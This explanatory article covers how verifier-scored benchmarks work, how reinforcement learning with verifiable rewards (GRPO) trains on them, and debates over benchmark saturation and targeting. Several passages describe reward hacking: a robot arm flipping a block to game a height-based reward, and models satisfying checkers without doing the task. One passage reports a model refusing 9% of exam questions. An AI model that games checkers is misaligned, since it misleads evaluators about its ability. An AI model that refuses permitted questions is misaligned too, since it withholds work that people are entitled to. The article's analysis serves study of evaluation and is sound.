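# Can reinforcement learning saturate any verifiable benchmark, and what do scores mean once models are trained towards them?

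## How benchmarks score models and how reinforcement learning trains on a checker

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence models. For large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate new text one fragment, or token, at a time), the tasks range from school arithmetic to repairs on real software. On many benchmarks, a program called a verifier, or checker, marks the model's work by comparing its answer with a stored one or by running its code to see whether it works. These marks can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. AI developers widely adopted this kind of training in 2025. Researchers have since disagreed about how far it can raise scores on benchmarks that a program can mark, and about what one can infer from a high score afterwards.

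### A maths item and a coding item

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps of arithmetic. In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find her total. The answer key lists 72. A short program extracts the final number from each response and compares it with the key. It doesn't grade the working, so a muddled argument that happens to arrive at 72 gets full credit.

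Code is hard to score against a stored answer, because many different programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore scored programs by what they do. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 small problems in the programming language Python. One is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, and the prompt gives an example: [1, 2, 3] should become [2, 3, 4]. The checker runs the function on unit tests, which supply an input and compare the output with the right one. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests, which are not in the prompt. Because a model's code may do damage when it runs, Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer.

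Both teams wanted test problems that were new to the model. Cobbe and colleagues set aside about 1,000 problems for testing and 7,500 for training, and published both sets. They also avoided problems that differed only in surface detail, so that the test set would not repeat the training set. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because Codex, the OpenAI model they were testing, had been trained on a large part of GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. More than ten public collections on GitHub already contained solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces. Even so, the team did not think that writing a problem by hand guaranteed it was new.

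A benchmark score estimates a model's ability much as an opinion poll estimates public opinion. The test items represent a far larger population of problems that could have been written in the same way, and the share a model solves estimates the share it would solve across that population. With 1,000 items, a model whose true rate is 80% will usually score within two or three points of it. The estimate fails if the model is more familiar with the test items than with the rest of the population. A model that has memorized "72" as the answer to the problem about Natalia can answer it correctly without being able to halve 48. It has no memorized answer to an unseen item, so evaluators took success on unseen items as evidence of a method that would work on other problems too. Success on grade-school word problems was always weaker evidence of "mathematical reasoning" in general.

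### Scoring more than one attempt

Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Ordinary accuracy, with one attempt per task, goes by the name pass@1. The more general pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that a single attempt at some task succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that task

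pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 1%, the probability that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 0.076, so pass@256 is about 92%. On HumanEval, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 70.2% within 100. The extra solutions are of limited use to a person who has no tests to run, who would still have to pick out a working program from the hundred. But they show that the model can produce a correct answer, which matters a good deal once training selects for correct answers.

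In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues show that estimating it from a sample of attempts and putting the estimate into the formula gives a biased result. They instead draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. They then work out the chance that k attempts picked from those n would include at least one pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If 2 attempts in 200 pass, this puts pass@100 at 75%, while the simple formula with p = 1% gives 63%. The estimator is still in use: *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on generating code in several programming languages, applies it with hidden tests.

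The two measures can move in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model for 100 passes on the same written solutions. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose more or less steadily, but the share of problems it solved within 100 attempts peaked in the first few passes and then fell. They attributed this to overconfidence, which made the model's attempts too similar to cover the range of possible solutions.

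### One step of training on a checker

Cobbe and colleagues' model learned by imitating solutions that people had written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not need written solutions. The model attempts tasks, a verifier grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make the attempts that passed more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open family of language models, gave the method its name. In that work, a correct answer receives a fixed reward and anything else receives zero. The verifier replaces the reward model used in earlier reinforcement learning, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Developers use the term "environment" for a set of training tasks packaged with a verifier.

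Most RLVR now uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO with a learned reward model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), then used it with rule-based checkers in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A step of GRPO begins with the model making a group of attempts at a question. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the question about Natalia's clips, and two end in the correct answer, 72. The checker gives those two a 1 and the other six a 0.

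The algorithm next computes an advantage for each attempt, a number for how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The mean of two ones and six zeros is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages across the group add up to zero.

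The step ends by updating the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The update makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and those in the six wrong ones less probable, weighted by the advantage. A clipping rule and a penalty keep the change small. The clipping rule removes the incentive to move an attempt's probability further once it has shifted by a set proportion, and the penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. The updated model then attempts a new batch of questions. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so the update reinforces a needless detour in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem. Shi and colleagues count this among the method's basic limitations.

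*Tulu 3* had used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's own average as the yardstick and saves the cost of that network. It also makes the size of the lesson depend on how the group as a whole has done:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
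|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (none correct) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none wrong) |

GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success among failures and strongly discourages a lone failure among successes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the attempts get the same score. Sebastian Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025), however, lists a version of GRPO without that division among the year's improvements to the algorithm.

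When all eight attempts fail, the group provides no training signal, because every attempt's score equals the average. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The pass@k formula gives the probability that a whole group fails. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, only about 15% of its groups of 16 on that question will contain a success, and the other 85% will provide no training signal.

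DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, using groups of 16 attempts per question. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, producing 512 attempts. For maths, the checker compared the boxed final answer with the key. For competition programming, it ran the code on test cases. A smaller rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places in its output. Over the run, pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

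### The same item as test and as training material

DeepSeek scored AIME answers in almost exactly the same way as answers to its training problems. A rule-based program found the boxed answer and checked it against a reference. Any benchmark item with a checker already has what an RLVR training item needs, which is a task, an answer key or set of tests, and a rule for comparing the response with them. An evaluator averages the scores across items and publishes the result, while a training program uses each score to compute the advantage. Either kind of item can be turned into the other with no new writing and hardly any new code.

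*Tulu 3* is the clearest case. Its training set had 29,946 prompts, each with a checker, and about half of them were the training portions of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder benchmark of the same type. The developers placed before each of these problems the same worked examples they used in evaluation, and for MATH they also used the evaluation's rules for extracting and checking an answer. On the test portions, the smaller of two models rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while its average over all the benchmarks in the comparison rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The larger model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, which the developers thought was probably already close to the ceiling. The gains are sound by the older standard, since the test problems were kept out of this training, but the training was aimed at those two tests in particular, in format as well as subject.

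A developer can get this kind of material without using a benchmark's own problems. DeepSeek's pool for reinforcement learning held 26,000 maths problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 problems from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by a program. The pool also included bug-fixing problems from GitHub, each with a description of the fault, the faulty code and a set of unit tests. Items in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which DeepSeek reported scores, have the same form.

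DeepSeek could sometimes build a checker when it lacked one. To prepare other training data, it collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that keep their tests private. A language model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The developers threw out any test that correct past submissions failed, then chose tests from the rest that caught incorrect submissions. But they left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning because it was too hard to determine whether a proof was correct.

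DeepSeek published its results in January 2025, and by Raschka's account practically every major developer then released a "reasoning" model, one that writes out its working before it answers. He cites DeepSeek's estimate that the extra training cost $294,000 on top of the cost of the original model, far less than most people had assumed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in a passage the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced that December. In another extract on Willison's site, Karpathy explains that RLVR improved capability so much for its cost that developers used computing power for it that they had meant for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from raw text. He adds that models stayed about the same size that year, while their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer.

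The economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in 1975 with British monetary policy in mind. It is best known in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Karpathy (2025) argues in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that benchmarks are prone to becoming targets because they are verifiable environments "almost by construction".

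## The argument that any checkable benchmark can be saturated

Two AI researchers gave the argument its best-known forms in 2025, one as a hopeful prediction about tasks and the other as a complaint about benchmarks. The prediction starts from the observation that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but can be checked quickly. Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

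Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a thorough set of test cases makes it nearly as easy to check code. Benchmark writers routinely do this preparation.

His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that any task "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

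- Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
- Fast checking: a check takes no more than a few seconds.
- Scalable checking: a computer can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the checker's mark closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the marks rank solutions from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei says that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions. Most don't give a continuous reward, because they mark each answer right or wrong. Averaging these marks over many examples gives a continuous number, as he points out, but this helps only if some of the attempts pass.

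Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The record therefore cannot show that AI solved the others because they were easy to check.

Karpathy reaches a gloomier conclusion from the same starting point. He argues in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that benchmarks are ready-made environments, so developers can target them with RLVR and also with weaker methods such as training on synthetic data (examples that a program or model generates). Training aimed at raising scores on particular benchmarks is informally called "benchmaxxing". He says teams at AI companies do it by building environments next to the small regions that benchmarks occupy in embedding space, a numerical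 map on which texts with similar content lie close together. The resulting model has spikes of ability around the benchmarks and much less ability elsewhere. Karpathy lost trust in benchmarks during 2025, and he asks what it would look like to "crush all the benchmarks but still not get AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He gives no documented case of a company building environments around benchmarks in this way.

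Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to tasks without a single right answer. Their example is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which a language model grades answers about health using rubrics written by more than 260 physicians. They argue that reinforcement learning can improve anything that can be measured. This is a much weaker claim than Wei's, which is about solving tasks. If training raised a score from 40% to 60% and no further, the result would fit Patel and AJ's claim but not Wei's.

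### The argument step by step

Put together, these statements suggest an argument with four premises and two conclusions:

1. A developer can turn any automatically scored benchmark into a training environment, or can build environments that resemble it.
2. Given enough computing power, reinforcement learning on those environments raises the score to the benchmark's ceiling.
3. Developers have the motive and the means to do this.

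The conclusion is that the benchmarks that matter to developers will saturate, meaning the best models will all score near the ceiling and their scores will no longer distinguish them.

4. A gain that comes from targeted training says less about the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure than the same gain would without it.

   *Conclusion:* scores on those benchmarks will lose much of their meaning.

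Premise 1 is the most secure. *Tulu 3* used the training portions of two benchmarks in this way, and the conversion has since become routine. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes software that puts many benchmarks into one runnable format. One of them is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The software shuffles the answer options, reads the letter the model writes to a file and compares it with the answer key. To test the conversion, the developers submitted the reference answers and confirmed they scored 100%. They built the software for evaluation, but a developer could also train models on the converted tasks.

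Premise 2 fails if training stalls before the score reaches its ceiling, and "Where reinforcement learning fails to raise a score" examines cases where this happens. "Recalled answers, familiarity with the task, and skill" and "What a score still measures after models are trained towards it" test premise 4. The evidence for premise 3 comes mainly from what developers buy.

### The trade in training environments

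High benchmark scores bring publicity. Within an hour of Anthropic releasing two models in November 2026, Franzen (2026) published *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, with "record-high benchmarks" in the headline. Such coverage gives every developer a reason to want higher scores, but it does not show that any of them trained for particular tests.

The means are better documented. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell environments. Some products are code repositories with a bug to fix and tests to pass, much like the items in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Others are working copies of commercial software. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. An employee of one seller estimated that customers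 ask for environments for reinforcement learning 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. Barber and Denain also collected prices:

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
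| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power per task during training. At these rates, 500 tasks similar to a benchmark's would cost between $100,000 and $1 million to buy and about $1.2 million to train on. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A developer spending that much could target many benchmarks at relatively little extra cost.

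Halluminate, a company of nine people, tests models on financial work, finds where they fail, and builds and sells training environments aimed at those failures, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). In August 2026 the company published a benchmark of 88 tasks based on the checks that private-equity firms make before buying a company. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%. Halluminate's chief executive says four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers. He also estimates that the company must roughly double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful for training. If he is right, training environments become less useful as models improve, just as benchmarks do.

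Other companies and investors have followed. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new projects involved environments, Shao reports. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million for environments that both train and test AI agents, and its backers included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Dina (2026) in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that in October the head of Microsoft's AI division joined a round of investment in simulated workplaces. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with them, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), but this covers all kinds of data work and nobody has published a separate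 figure for environments.

All this shows that developers could target almost any benchmark they chose, but it is much less clear how often they do. Barber and Denain name office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, as a major area of growth. The founder of one seller told them that office work suits developers because they look for valuable, quantifiable tasks. Their interviewees also said that buyers want tasks the current model passes in at least 2% or 3% of attempts, and may drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time, because the model then learns more from harder tasks. This way of choosing tasks does not aim for the highest possible score on each one.

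There is some direct evidence that companies target benchmarks. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, has offered bounties for new ones, including environments based on prominent benchmarks. The leading developers are harder to observe. Barber and Denain report that these developers build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Premise 3 is therefore well supported as a claim about what developers can do, but the evidence for what the largest companies are doing is mostly testimony from insiders such as Karpathy.

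### Three readings of "can be saturated"

What the argument proves depends on whether the model trains on the benchmark's exact items, on similar items with the same form and subject, or on neither.

Training on a benchmark's exact items and their answers almost guarantees saturation. The satirical paper *Pretraining on the test set is all you need* (Schaeffer, 2023) presents training on benchmark questions as a "novel technique" and reports scores of 100% on every benchmark tested.

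Working directly on a test item can be legitimate when the item is an unsolved problem, because people want the solution even if the method is useless on other problems. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check, searches for things like the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side length one. With a benchmark item, evaluators already have the answer and ask the question only to learn what else the model could do.

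Karpathy describes training on tasks that resemble the benchmark's. The success of this training depends on whether the benchmark's items share a method that the model can learn from similar tasks. Grade-school word problems clearly share one, since practice on one set helps with another.

If a model reaches a benchmark's ceiling without training on its items or similar ones, the most likely explanation is that the model has become more capable in general. This is the most ambitious reading of premise 2. Premise 4 does not apply in this case, because there is no targeted training to discount.

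The two halves of the argument are therefore in tension. Premise 2 is easiest to defend for training on a benchmark's exact items, which also does the most damage to the score's meaning. A model that reached the ceiling without any targeting would be the strongest evidence of what reinforcement learning can do, and its score would mean roughly what the benchmark's designers hoped. Anyone who supports premise 2 with examples of general progress and premise 4 with examples of memorized answers is talking about two different kinds of training.

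Models can also hack a benchmark, meaning they satisfy the checker without doing the task. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. Models can reach 100% on a benchmark with a flaw like this by hacking it, but they have mastered it only if they do the tasks as intended. Wei's word "solved" implies mastery, whereas premise 2 is only about the score.

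Hacking can occur with any of the three kinds of training, although Karpathy calls verifiable rewards "non-gameable". The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to hacking as the most important quality in an environment, and one said achieving it takes "many many iterations".

### A benchmark of codes and a benchmark of keys

Two invented benchmarks make the differences easier to see. The first has 500 numbered boxes, each with a random four-digit code. The prompt gives a box's number, the model replies with a code, and a program checks whether the code is correct. An untrained model that guesses evenly among the 10,000 possible codes will score about 0.01%.

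Reinforcement learning on these exact items starts slowly. With groups of 16 attempts, only about one group in 625 contains a correct guess, and the rest provide no training signal. When a group does contain one, GRPO gives the correct code an advantage of +3.87, which makes it more probable for that box, so the next success comes sooner. A first success takes about 10,000 tries per box on average, or 5 million for all 500. A developer willing to run that many tries could get the score to 100%, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training, each a long solution rather than four digits.

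The checker in this example has no flaw and the model has not hacked it, since every code the model gives is correct. But on 500 new boxes, the trained model will again be right about once in 10,000 guesses. Practice on other boxes would not have helped with the original 500 either, because one random code carries no information about another.

The second benchmark replaces each code with a 128-bit key, a random string of 128 zeros and ones. Checking an answer is just as quick, but there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion billion guesses a second, the average wait for a single success would be about 11 trillion years, so reinforcement learning would never receive a signal. If the developer supplied the answers, a model trained by imitation could memorize all 500 keys, because they fit into 8,000 bytes.

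| Training | Score on the codes | Score on the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the answer key | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on the exact items | 100%, after millions of attempts | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on lookalikes | about 0.01% | 0% |
| Neither | about 0.01% | 0% |

Both benchmarks meet the same four of Wei's conditions, so verifiability in that sense cannot explain why one is learnable and the other is not. Continuous reward would make the other learnable too. If the checker reported how many of the 128 bits were right, a program could change one bit at a time, keep the changes that helped and recover the key in about 130 checks. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail marks over many attempts as a substitute, but here that would produce only zeros.

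Real benchmarks are easier to learn than either example. The answer to a maths problem follows from the question, so a model with some relevant skill does far better than blind guessing, and what it learns from one problem may help with the next. How much training can raise the score then depends largely on how often the model gets a correct answer before training.

### Is "possible to solve" an empty condition?

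Wei could answer that the keys are not a counterexample, because his law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". But if a task counts as possible only when AI eventually solves it, the law is true by definition. Whenever training failed, a defender could say that the task had been impossible all along.

The best reply is to decide what "possible" means before the training starts. One could count a task as possible if a person or program has already done it with the same information and a feasible number of tries. This definition includes every exam question that an expert has worked out and the four-digit codes, which anyone could find by repeatedly guessing and using the checker, but it excludes the keys. The law could then be tested, because it would be wrong if experts could do a benchmark and a program could mark it, but models stayed far below the experts after years of heavy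 training.

Wei also predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions within the next few years, which gives the forecast at least a rough deadline. The first half of his law implies that, among tasks people find equally hard, AI should learn the easily checked ones sooner. Researchers could test this without settling which tasks are solvable.

The repaired claim excludes problems that nobody has yet solved, which were the ones that made AlphaEvolve exciting. It is a sensible forecast about benchmarks with answer keys, but calling it a law adds no evidence for it.

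### The record of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of that forecast because its makers tried hard to write questions that models could not answer. It contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts across more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. Every question has a known, short answer. A language model marks the responses, so that a fraction and the equivalent decimal both count as correct.

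The best score on the full set in that paper was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. Phan and colleagues noted that models often went quickly from near-zero to near-perfect scores, and thought it plausible that scores would pass 50% by the end of 2025. That forecast was slightly early, as *Watson & Holmes* (February 2026) reported a top score of about 38% on the exam's public leaderboard.

Scores then rose quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% unaided and 64.7% with tools such as web search, according to an online digest, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, of the model's system card. Its successor, Claude Fable 5, scored 53% in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis despite refusing to answer 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

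The rise from 8% to nearly 65% in about 15 months fits Wei's law, and it came on a benchmark meant to be the last of its kind. But some of the rise has nothing to do with training. o1 was tested without web search, which added about eight points to Mythos Preview's score. The starting score was also artificially low, because Phan and colleagues put each proposed question to several leading models and sent it on to human reviewers only if the models failed. About 13,000 questions got through, from more than 70,000 logged attempts. The exam therefore concentrates on the weaknesses of late-2024 models, and a new model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would probably have scored higher.

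The rest of the rise is compatible with all three readings. The questions have been public since January 2025, so models may have trained on the exact items. Developers also hire scientists with doctorates to write difficult questions with checkable answers, as Patel and AJ describe, and these could easily serve as lookalikes. Or the models' knowledge and reasoning may have improved. Any of these could produce a fast rise, so its speed does not help to decide between them.

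Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions, which would help detect memorization because a model that had memorized the public answers should do noticeably worse on the private ones. Training on lookalike questions, however, would raise both scores, and so would a general improvement in ability. To tell those two apart, an evaluator would need to test the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form or know what the developer had trained on. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic guarded against copying during the test by blocking websites known to discuss the exam, having another model review the transcripts, and marking answers wrong if the model had looked them up. These precautions can't show what the model had already seen in training.

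## What saturation is and how common it is

In the argument, a benchmark is saturated when the best models tie near its ceiling. People also use the word when a model has a perfect score, when models match human performance, or when the best models are just as hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this last case "stagnation" in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and reserve "saturation" for ties near the top.

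A benchmark can saturate without any model getting a perfect score. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, too close together to rank.

Models can match human performance on a benchmark without saturating it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests that award points instead of marking entries right or wrong. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that nearly half of the models' runs beat the median human contestant, yet the points still divided the ten best models into three distinct groups. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

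Stagnation can end. Conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where models had similar scores until a new kind of model pulled ahead. A tie between ten models at 60%, for example, would make a benchmark useless for ranking them, but it would be no evidence for premise 2, which says that training takes scores to the ceiling.

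### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in their scores. For a model with score s on a test with an effective size of m items, they estimate the standard error, the typical size of the random error, as

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / m).

They combine the errors of the two models to get the standard error of the gap:

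standard error of gap = √(s₁(1 − s₁) / m + s₅(1 − s₅) / m).

Dividing the gap by this number gives R, and the index follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of gap

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.7 or above "high" and values of 0.9 or above "very high".

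Suppose the best model scores 81% on a benchmark of 500 items and the fifth-best scores 78%, a difference of 15 questions. The obvious choice for m is 500. By default, however, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, which is about 22. The choice changes the result completely:

| Effective size | Standard error of gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √500, about 22 | 12.1 points | 0.25 | 0.94 | very high |
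| 500 | 2.6 points | 1.18 | 0.25 | low |

They use the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. The square root reduces the effect of size, but it isn't based on a measurement of the noise. It treats a 500-item test as though it had 22 items, so the first and fifth models in the example would have to be about 24 points apart to differ significantly at the usual 95% level.

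The same thing happens with real scores. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, the first and fifth models in the study were 11.4 points apart. That gap is 1.23 standard errors under the default, which is too small to separate the models by the study's significance test, but it is nearly nine standard errors if all 2,500 questions are counted.

The labels are still unreliable when the full number is used. The index for MATH-500 would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, or "low", even though its five best models were all within two points of a perfect score. Their scores would still not differ significantly, because the gap between them would be only 1.4 standard errors and significance requires 1.96. A low index therefore does not mean that a benchmark can reliably rank the best models.

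Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices mattered. Switching from the square root to the full size left the order of the benchmarks largely intact (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. When the first model was compared with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% kept the same label. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

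### The study of 60 benchmarks

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their candidates from 61 reports by developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. They left out anything with images. The figure of nearly half therefore applies to well-known text benchmarks, and less famous ones may differ.

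The 29 benchmarks also include cases of stagnation. The index uses the best observed score in place of an independent estimate of the highest achievable score, so a high index can mean that models have tied near the top or far below it. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, but its best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation.

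A benchmark's age and the size of its test set predicted the index most consistently when all the properties were analysed together. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% of those older than five years, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

The effect of size is partly built into the formula. If the test in the example had 50,000 items instead of 500 and the scores stayed at 81% and 78%, the default index would drop from 0.94 to 0.54. A larger test does measure small gaps more precisely, so the advice to write more items is sound. But the correlation is weak evidence that large benchmarks are harder for developers to target.

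Age is more relevant to the argument, because developers have had more time to train towards an old benchmark. But old benchmarks were also written for weaker models, so general progress would produce the same pattern. Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that developers repeatedly optimize against a fixed target, but acknowledge that their data cannot identify the cause. They also cite research from 2022 that found saturation was already common. RLVR was not named until two years later, so benchmarks did not need it to saturate.

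The study found almost no correlation (0.05) between how often developers report a benchmark and how soon it saturates. One might expect a stronger correlation if targeting were the main cause. This is only weak evidence against targeting, though, because the selection had already removed most of the benchmarks that developers rarely report.

Several other design choices made little difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options, and multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated largely because they were newer. However, tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

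### Private test sets in the study

Akhtar and colleagues expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than those with private test sets, which evaluators withhold from the people who train models. They found no statistically meaningful difference and concluded that benchmark creators should not rely on secrecy alone.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. If keeping a benchmark private halved the rate of high saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four private benchmarks were highly saturated, and the comparison would then show no benefit.

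The study is also observational. Nobody randomly assigned benchmarks to be public or private, and creators may have kept some tests private because they expected developers to target them. The data also do not establish the slides' claim that private sets have no protective effect "once distributional characteristics become known", because the study did not measure when developers learned what the private questions were like.

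The main purpose of keeping a test private is to stop models from memorizing the answers. Even a solid finding of no difference between public and private tests would not show whether private tests do this, because the index measures only how closely the best scores cluster. Five models that had learned the same skill without memorizing answers would cluster on a private test too, and their scores would be trustworthy.

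### Ties produced by pass/fail marking

Evaluators often retire a saturated benchmark and write a harder one, as Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports on leading models and found that only about a third of the results for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) were comparable with those for the same developer's previous leading model. The rest used a different benchmark, version, subset or set-up.

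Dong and colleagues argue that much of this turnover is unnecessary, because many ties come from how the work is scored. Most agent benchmarks reduce a long piece of work to a pass or a fail. As a result, small differences can't be told apart from noise, and work that is far better than the passing standard gets no extra credit.

The differences between the best scores on SWE-bench Verified have become too small to distinguish from noise. In September 2024 the ten best entries spanned 19.2 points. Two years later they spanned 3.6 points, between 76% and 80%, and no two differed significantly. Neighbouring entries were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while the method could reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more.

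The tests also accept some incorrect solutions. Dong and colleagues applied results from a stricter set of tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, with rates from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. This correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbours in the ranking that had not been exactly tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was essentially noise. The stricter tests did help separate agents with larger differences. Among the top 30 agents, they cut the number tied for first place from 23 to five.

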